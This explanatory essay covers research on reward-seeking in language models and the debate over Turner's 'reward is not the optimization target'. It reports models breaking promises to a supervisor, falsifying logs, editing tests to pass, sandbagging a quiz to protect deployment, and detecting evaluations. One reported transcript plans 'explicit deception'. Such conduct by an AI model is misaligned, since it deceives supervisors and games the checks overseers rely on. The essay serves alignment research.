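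On the four tasks where the researchers counted whose preferences the chains of thought mentioned, the grader's sometimes came up, but those of users, leadership or the law almost never did. So when a checkpoint adopted the grader's favourite quotation marks, it probably thought of the grader's preference without considering what users wanted. That still counts as reward-seeking under the researchers' definition, but it is less like a deliberate choice against users than the phrase "siding with the grader" suggests.

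### A promise to a supervisor

Programming style has no right answer, so the researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise to complete its task. In Broken Promises Coding, the model can finish the task only by using a restricted editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

This time, one copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

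| What the copy learned | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

*From Højmark and colleagues, with about 300 attempts for each figure.*

The late checkpoint mostly did what it had learned the grader rewarded. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it usually kept its promise. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, and one that ignored the documents would have broken its promise equally often whether the grader was said to reward honesty or finishing the task. The log-odds of breaking the promise differed between these two cases by about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

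The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Perhaps it already assumed that its grader rewarded completed tasks, as graders of code usually do. It became far more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect this is because both sets drew attention to honesty.

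In one transcript, the late checkpoint remembered a document about how OpenAI's leadership treats broken commitments, and wondered whether it was being tested on that. It reasoned that a grader running tests on the code would fail an unfinished task. It then planned to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception". The researchers hand-picked this transcript too, but it shows a model considering both OpenAI's leadership and the grader before it chose to satisfy the grader.

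The pattern was similar in Log Falsification. The late checkpoint's willingness to falsify the report depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early checkpoint's did.

Each figure comes from a single fine-tuned copy, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. Chance is unlikely to account for much of a 78-point gap. When the researchers repeated one programming-style experiment five times on a smaller model, the results at each stage stayed within 4 to 6 points of each other. Those five runs shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably somewhat larger.

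These results are for versions of o3 that no customer used. Højmark and colleagues didn't apply the method to the released o3, which hardly ever falsified the logs in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests. We don't know whether safety training made the model care less about its grader or taught it that graders reward honesty, because either would have produced the same improvement in that test.

### What models learn from cheating

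Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used reinforcement learning to train two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks. The reward depended only on whether the code passed a set of tests, and both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks.

Højmark and colleagues had no part in training these models, which makes them a useful check. They measured how strongly each model's choice between comprehensions and for-loops followed the grader's supposed preference:

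| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

*Average gap in the grader's favour, in percentage points, on short Python tasks. From Højmark and colleagues.*

The ranking agrees with Redwood's own impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to pursue reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

The effect spread surprisingly far. The training had rewarded passing the tests by any means, while the fake documents were about programming style and never mentioned editing tests. A habit of editing test files would not explain why the models changed how they build lists. The result therefore suggests that these models learned something more general, such as "find out what the grader wants and do that".

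But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning, because Højmark and colleagues compared the cheating models with the originals, which had not received the extra training. A fairer comparison would include a third model trained for just as long on tasks with tests it couldn't edit. If that model's gap also rose from 33 to about 86, cheating wouldn't be needed to explain the increase.

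While o3's attention to its grader grew in that stretch of training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments. This suggests that such attention can grow without widespread cheating.

The researchers also asked the cheating gpt-oss-120b which programming style users preferred. It gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts. In those attempts, it typically tried to look up the answer in a code repository, on the web or in some other source it couldn't access. The researchers interpret this as the same habit of hunting for information about the grader, even in a conversation where there was nothing to find.

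Other work has found more harmful generalization. According to Højmark and colleagues, earlier studies found that models trained on obvious reward hacking then misbehaved more in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy that reduces the mismatch between what developers ask for and what they reward, for example by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. This gives the model less reason to learn to satisfy the grader against its developers' wishes, but the model can still generalize in undesirable ways.

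Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for this kind of broader change in o3. They ran some of the same evaluations that had revealed it elsewhere and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. They also didn't see the model adopt a villainous persona, as some models have after training on bad behaviour. The late checkpoint lied in certain tasks but didn't seem to have become generally malicious.

### Why wider training may not remove reward-seeking

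Moving the coin in some training levels worked because running right earned less reward in those levels. To use the same fix on a model that pursues its grader's approval, developers would need situations in which pursuing approval earns less reward than doing what they intended. But the grader's approval is the reward in training, however varied the tasks are. If the grader judges correctly, a model that pursues approval and a model that does what developers intended both earn full reward. If the grader makes a mistake, the model that pursues approval can exploit it and earn more.

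A reward-seeking model can still lose reward by misjudging what its grader will reward. Training will then push the model to change, but the smallest change that fixes the problem may be to predict the grader better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that when metagaming leads a model to the wrong answer in safety training, it may be easier for the model to slightly adjust what it expects the environment to reward than to start reasoning from the intended motives.

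Højmark and colleagues cite some early support for this worry. In a 2025 experiment by Schoen and others, training against deceptive behaviour generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

When both kinds of model satisfy the grader, inductive bias determines which one training produces, as it did with the game agents. Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to favour reward-seeking because "do what the grader rewards" works in almost every environment, whereas a model that follows its developers' intentions has to work out a different intention each time. But in many tasks the simplest way to get a good score is to do the task, and a model that also speculates about hidden graders has more chances to make mistakes. The increase during o3's training is some evidence for the researchers' view, but it comes from a single training run.

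Developers could also use information other than the reward, for example by measuring the gap at regular intervals during training. A sudden increase might mean that the grader has begun to reward something the model recognizes as unintended. Højmark and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it on a live training run.

### Models that recognize the test

The researchers also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which takes fewer resources than using fake documents. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint shifted towards the grader wherever the statement appeared. But the late checkpoint didn't shift more than the early one, and in several conditions it shifted less, which contradicts the results from the fake documents.

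GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training, gave even less stable results. When the user's message stated the conflict, the model favoured the grader over the other two parties by 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added one line hinting that the task had a hidden purpose, those gaps became −9 and −5. In one case, the model wrote that the grader's stated preference might be a trap.

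Højmark and colleagues conclude that metagaming makes this kind of measurement unreliable. A model that suspects it is being tested may give the answer it thinks the testers want. They observed more metagaming in the late checkpoint than in the early one, although the late checkpoint rarely both said it had recognized the test and then chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which would shrink its gaps for an unrelated reason.

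I find this explanation reasonable but not conclusive. The researchers had checked the method of stating preferences in the prompt by instructing models to favour one party, and the method identified which. They distrust it here and trust the fake documents partly because only the fake documents showed the increase they expected. Under both methods, the early and late checkpoints respond to what they believe about the grader. The claim that this response grew during training depends much more on which method is right.

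A model could also recognize that the documents are fake. The researchers used other language models to search about 80,000 samples for signs of doubt, then reviewed the most suspicious ones by hand. They found one case, in which a cheating model considered that the information might be a "red herring". The search could only detect doubts that the models wrote down, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

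The method is also uncertain because the fine-tuned copies are new models, while the conclusions are supposed to apply to the original. The researchers assume that the documents changed only what the copies believed about each party, but they didn't compare the copies with the original across a wide range of unrelated tasks.

### Signs in newer models

Several reports on newer models are consistent with reward-seeking, although none measures it in this way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's testing. Early in training, the model speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its work to match. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations also found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

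When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a chain of thought, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. However, according to Anthropic's system card, the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

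METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues note that the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task, it tried to get information about the hidden tests. We would expect a reward-seeking model to cheat and to look for information about hidden tests, but a model could also cheat out of a narrow habit, like the model in the earlier example that always skips difficult tests.

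### Approval as an end or a means

Even a perfect measurement of the gap wouldn't show why a model wants its grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might value something else, such as keeping its current goals or gaining influence later, and expect good scores to protect it from being modified. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both cases. In the promise task, both kinds of model would break the promise when they believed the grader rewarded completion.

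A model that values approval for its own sake would keep trying to please any grader it thought was present, so it is a problem mainly when graders are absent or easily fooled. A model that uses approval as a means to another goal might behave well for years and then stop, because it would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect that goal.

o3's chains of thought haven't shown which kind of model it was at the end of its capabilities training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found its reasoning so elaborate that they struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training. The model switched between words like "reward", "grade" and "score", and sometimes described the same situation as both an evaluation and a training environment.

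In the quiz where a high score would block deployment, the released o3 sometimes answered questions wrongly on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it did so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or its abilities. A model that cared only about its quiz score would have no reason to do this, so o3 may have cared about something else. But it might have believed that a hidden grader rewarded low scores. Even if it did care about deployment in this quiz, it may have sought approval elsewhere for a different reason. The model may not have had one consistent motive. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation, so it might reason about graders when it writes code and rely on other habits in conversation.

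The fake-document method could be adapted to test why a model seeks the grader's approval. Two copies of a model would both learn that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops. Only one would also learn that OpenAI discards the grader's scores, so they never affect a model's training or deployment. If the model seeks approval as an end in itself, both copies should keep using comprehensions. If it seeks approval as a means to something else, the copy that believes the scores have no effect should stop.

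## Should the reward be treated as the agent's objective?

Textbooks describe the reward as the agent's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that this is a mistake. People have disputed his argument since 2022, though both sides accept the same mathematics.

### What the reward does to the weights

PPO and a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE are policy-gradient methods. After an episode with a single action, REINFORCE changes the weights by this amount:

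learning rate × return × ∇ log π(action | observation)

Here π(action | observation) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The learning rate is a small fixed number. The return scales the change, and a negative return reverses it. In a longer episode, the algorithm adds up the changes for all the actions.

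Suppose a policy has only one weight, w. It goes right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise goes left, so at w = 0 the two are equally likely. The policy goes right once. For this action, the ∇ term equals 1 minus the probability of going right, which is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the result depends on the return:

| Return | Change in w | Probability of going right next time |
|---|---|---|
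| 10 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | +0.25 | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −10 | −0.5 | 38% |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

The return affects how the weight w changes during training, but the policy uses only w to choose its next action. If we deleted the reward function after training, the policy would behave exactly as before. A policy with one weight is too small to represent its reward, yet training still makes it earn more. A large network might come to represent its reward, but the update doesn't require it to.

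Many algorithms subtract the critic's predicted return from the actual return before updating w. If the critic predicted 10 and the agent gets 10, w doesn't change. If the critic predicted 2, the same return of 10 raises w by 0.4.

### Turner's two claims

Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task. He claims that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value their reward signal above all else. He also claims that reward serves to change the network, not to measure how good an outcome is.

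In 2023, he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free algorithms don't use a model of the environment to predict the results of actions. The CoinRun and maze agents were trained with this kind of algorithm.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. When the reward comes, the network is processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens tendencies such as grabbing trash when it comes into view. Later the robot discovers that the button produces the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward.

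The mathematics only partly supports this account. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he issued a correction saying that this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. These methods make a rewarded action more likely by changing whichever weights affect its probability. If the network already has the beginnings of a tendency to pursue reward, the update could strengthen it.

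Turner also argues that the robot has a reason to leave the button alone. If it cares about clearing up trash, it can predict that rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and ignores trash. But this applies only while the robot's weights are still changing, because otherwise pressing the button can't alter what it cares about. And a robot might try to earn high reward to protect its goals from training.

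Turner also argues that we can't infer that agents want reward just because training selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without making it people's main aim, so the inference isn't valid in general. A particular agent might still want reward, and Turner claims only that the selection argument is too weak on its own.

### How much of this was new?

Chris van Merwijk commented that the essay's basic point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper he wrote with Evan Hubinger and others. Hubinger added that the paper states very explicitly that nobody knows how to produce an agent that optimizes a specified reward function. Turner objected that the paper still calls the reward the "base objective".

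Van Merwijk asked whether this makes any difference. Two people could agree that a reward function affects behaviour only by changing the weights, and that it doesn't encode the trained model's goal, but still disagree about whether to call it an objective. Turner compared calling it one to calling a blue cake red. After rereading *Utility ≠ Reward*, another earlier piece, he accepted that at least some people had understood the point before him.

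They don't seem to disagree about how training works. The claim that rewards don't measure goodness is more substantial, but whether it's true depends on the reward function. Engineers sometimes use reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress so that the agent learns faster. An engineer who gives a robot a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the door doesn't value the steps themselves. Hubinger replied that people often do write reward functions as objectives. The 10 points for reaching the coin in CoinRun are a fair example.

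### Would training ever find the reward button?

Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return if they can try every action in every situation often enough. Suppose a switch 50 steps away gives a reward of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth about 605 now, so the best policy heads for the switch even if everything nearby gives 10. An algorithm that met the conditions of these proofs would find any such switch. Turner argues that the proofs are irrelevant to real-world agents, because an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

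Wei Dai proposed a way that training could still find the switch. Suppose an agent receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about this number, and considers trying to increase it but decides not to. A small change to the weights that reversed this decision would raise the agent's return, so training should favour that change. Quintin Pope replied that the algorithm can't do this, because it gets no gradient towards an option the agent never explores. Matthew Gray thought such a gradient would clearly exist.

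Oliver Sourbut suggested that the difference is between unlimited exploration and the limited exploration of real training. As an illustration, the one-weight policy can now either press a button for a reward of 100 or do its task for a reward of 1, and it presses the button on average once in a million episodes. Averaged over unlimited episodes, the update makes pressing more likely, as Gray expected. But in 100,000 episodes there is about a 90% chance that the policy never presses the button, in which case the updates make pressing very slightly less likely.

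If the agent presses the button once, REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of pressing from one in a million to about 2%. PPO would also raise the probability, but it would limit the size of the increase. For such cases, Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

A lot depends on how likely the agent is to try reward-directed behaviour. A network that starts from random weights and sees only a game's pixels has nothing resembling a plan to increase the score. But a large network can generalize from actions it has tried to ones it hasn't, so the chance of reward-directed behaviour isn't necessarily zero even if the agent never explores it.

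### What if the reward is slightly wrong?

Another objection, from Paul Christiano, is that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to pursue the task rather than the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating than by doing what the person wants.

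Steve Byrnes replied that training won't necessarily produce the policy that earns slightly more reward. Regularization, a common technique that discourages some settings of the weights, might favour the policy that earns slightly less. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion, because training may leave in place a policy that loses a little reward by never exploiting the raters' rare mistakes.

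Longer training usually reduces such a loss, and a less accurate grader makes more mistakes that the agent can exploit. Christiano's objection is therefore stronger for a model trained for a long time with an unreliable grader. It is weak for CoinRun, where the reward for the coin is always 10 and the agent can't influence how it is scored.

### Agents that plan for reward

Some systems pursue reward by design. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hubinger pointed out that someone with access to something like AIXI could directly build a reward maximizer. Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, but doesn't think real training leads to anything like it.

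The go program AlphaGo is a less extreme case. In *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum discussion of Turner's thesis, one participant argues that AlphaGo optimizes for reward because of how it searches for moves. At each step of a simulated game, it chooses the action with the highest total of two numbers:

Q(position, action) + u(position, action)

Q estimates the chance of winning after the action, and u is a bonus for exploring. AlphaGo calculates Q by combining a network's predictions with the results of simulated games, which it plays to the end and scores as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

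The simulated games use the actual reward, since the rules of go determine who wins, but the network's predictions are only learned estimates of it. The CoinRun critic learned to value the end wall as much as or more than the coin, and a search that relied on its predictions could look many moves ahead for a route to the wall. An explicit planner pursues whatever number it uses to compare plans, which need not be the training reward.

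The same discussion applies this idea to language models. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The whole system selects for a high score, even if the language model that generated the answers does not pursue high scores.

### Can model-free training produce a planner?

Another participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* argues that Turner's thesis fails even when limited to model-free algorithms, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that learns and plans by itself. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network learns to pull the left one. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, the network keeps pulling the left one and gets nothing.

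In meta-reinforcement learning, a network that remembers its past rewards can adapt when the levers are swapped. It pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches. The participant thinks this network has learned to model the environment and optimizes reward, even though the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

The example can't show that the network values reward. Turner's definition requires a choice between the completed task and the reward, and we can't offer the network that choice because pulling a lever achieves nothing apart from the reward. The participant also notes that a one-line rule based on recent rewards could replace the network and would need much less computation. Such a rule would respond to reward, but few people would say that it wants anything.

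The participant cites Bhoopchand and colleagues' work as another good example of agents optimizing reward. That description fits their simpler agent, which learned to experiment, but not their full agent, which kept following a partner that was wrong despite the penalties.

Seth Herd, who has studied how the human brain learns from reward, expects capable agents that plan with a model to optimize reward more strictly than people do. He thinks people also optimize for reward, but badly. Most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them a simulated life of perfect experiences, and some sacrifice themselves for others. Herd suggests that people would refuse the machine because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs the pleasures they would gain.

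He acknowledges that his answer rests on theory rather than experiments. The behaviour he describes also fits Turner's view that people learn to value the things that accompanied reward, such as their families. Turner accepts that people care somewhat about reward itself. He thinks that if people could have only the pizza or the pleasure of eating it, most would choose the pleasure. If both theories can explain whatever people choose, those choices are poor evidence for either one.

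### Would more capable agents value reward?

*Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver and others, is often cited in this debate. It hypothesizes that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to drive behaviour with most attributes of intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. Turner initially used it as evidence that famous researchers mistake the reward for the agent's objective.

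Richard Ngo answered that the hypothesis is compatible with Turner's claims. Reward could be enough to train intelligent behaviour whether the trained policy aims at reward or at almost anything else. Turner then reread the paper, accepted that he had misunderstood part of it and provisionally withdrew his comment, though he still disagreed with parts of the paper.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue more directly that advanced agents would interfere with how they receive reward. Their argument depends on the agent's uncertainty about its goal, although Turner describes their paper as a strong version of the view that policies will maximize reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning.

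The argument is weakest in the assumption that the agent forms hypotheses about what its reward means and plans to achieve whatever it concludes. The update rule doesn't guarantee that training produces such an agent. The CoinRun agent never observed its reward, and nothing suggests that it formed hypotheses about it. A language model that can reason about its grader is closer to this kind of agent.

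### Why language models are different

Turner argued that reward-seeking probably has to begin early in training to become an agent's main goal, but that an agent knows nothing about reward at that stage. In 2022, he noted that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

He has since withdrawn this argument. He explains in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start and training can strengthen them. In the button example, the probability of trying reward-directed behaviour may be far higher than one in a million.

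Some critics say that the original thesis never covered language models. One commenter in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* considers them model-based even before any reinforcement learning. PPO is a model-free algorithm whatever network it trains, so Turner's restriction doesn't strictly exclude language models. But if the network already models the world, including its own training, we can infer little about how it chooses its actions from the fact that the algorithm is model-free.

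Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes reward optimization from reward hacking, such as writing the expected answers into code, which a model can do without having reward as its goal.

As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude edited it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is reasonable evidence against a strong drive to tamper with reward, but a model might also leave the function alone because it doesn't consider editing it or because it predicts that someone would notice.

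The boundary between these behaviours isn't always clear. A commenter on the same essay mentions a model that had to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so it always returned zero. Another commenter regards the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it. On that view, the model faked a measurement but didn't interfere with the reward function itself.

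A third comment describes a middle position, in which OpenAI's o3 seems to want to "solve the task" but counts tampering with the tests as solving it. Its idea of the task is therefore closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. Still, the commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. Another comment on Turner's follow-up supports such doubts by arguing that a model would learn to want literal reward only if it came across opportunities to get it directly, and that commercial training probably makes these very hard to find.

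How we classify the late o3 checkpoint depends on the definition. When it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though this meant leaving the task unfinished. That resembles a preference for reward without the completed task, so it is some evidence against Turner's thesis in its 2022 form. But "reliably" is a strict requirement, and the checkpoint's response to its grader varied between tasks.

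This evidence would not refute Turner's new prediction. To refute it, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, as a result of ordinary reinforcement learning, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. The 2022 definition didn't include that last condition. A model that studied its grader and produced whatever the grader scored highly, without touching the scoring code, could be a reward optimizer under the old definition without refuting the new prediction.

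### Which motives does training select for?

An agent that ignores a moved coin isn't pursuing the coin, but we can't infer much from this about what an agent would do if it understood where its reward came from. Different motives could lead such an agent to get high reward, and we need to know which of them training is likely to produce.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares fitness-seekers with schemers. A fitness-seeker, such as a reward-seeking model, wants whatever causes training to reinforce its behaviour. A schemer wants the same thing, but only because it serves a long-term goal. Each has a single goal that applies in every context. Like Højmark and colleagues, Redwood Research suggests that this might be an advantage, because training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations.

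Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of task, with 1,000 successful episodes of each. A habit that helps with only one kind of task can be reinforced at most 1,000 times, while a general habit of working out what earns reward could be reinforced 10,000 times. Turner had already suggested in 2022 that broad training might favour thoughts about reward in this way, though no more strongly than it favours doing the rewarded activities.

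The arithmetic also assumes that the general habit contributes to success in every task. Its advantage should be largest in tasks with unclear instructions or exploitable tests, where knowing what the grader rewards changes the answer.

Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check that seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If the check always passes during training, it never changes what the model does, so it might atrophy, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

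Brown and Young's maze agents kept their preferences, which gives some reason to doubt that unused motives disappear. But the agents had no long-term plans, and their second stage of training was short, so this isn't direct evidence about schemers.

### Whose objective?

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Ngo suggests talking about the training algorithm's target and the policy's target separately, and avoiding "the agent's target" because it could mean either. Adding the designers' objective gives much the same three objectives that Shah and colleagues distinguish:

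| Example | Training algorithm's objective | Designers' objective | What the trained policy acts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Return on the training levels | Get the coin | The right-hand end |
| Simulated claw | Approval from supervisors watching through a camera | Grasp the ball | A position that looks like a grasp |
| Sokoban | Return, with 0.1 subtracted for each step | Solve the puzzle in few steps | Boxes on targets, by the first route that connects |

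*The designers' objectives are partly inferred from the rewards they chose.*

Given this distinction, the textbooks are right about the training algorithm. Daniel Filan defended a survey's statement that the agent's job is to find a policy that maximizes reward in the long run. He pointed out that if the algorithm didn't do this, researchers would use another one. It is a mistake, though, to assume without checking that the trained policy has the same objective as the algorithm.

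People can make this mistake without noticing, or seem to make it when they haven't. Turner describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to claim that trained policies maximize reward by default, and says Bengio was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader of Turner's account thought Bengio might have been talking about the training process, while Turner was talking about the finished policy. Turner didn't accept this, though he found Bengio's overall position confusing.

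The reward still gives a useful first guess about how a policy will behave in situations like those it trained on. One commenter on Turner's essay expects agents to approximately maximize reward in states they could easily reach during training, but makes no such prediction for other states. CoinRun agents fit this description well.

That a policy will pursue reward in a new situation is one hypothesis among several, and it has different versions. Moving the rewarded object tests whether the policy pursues that object, while changing a model's beliefs about its grader tests whether it pursues a high score. Neither experiment can replace the other, because a model could fetch every moved coin for the sake of its score, or ignore its grader and still pursue the wrong object.
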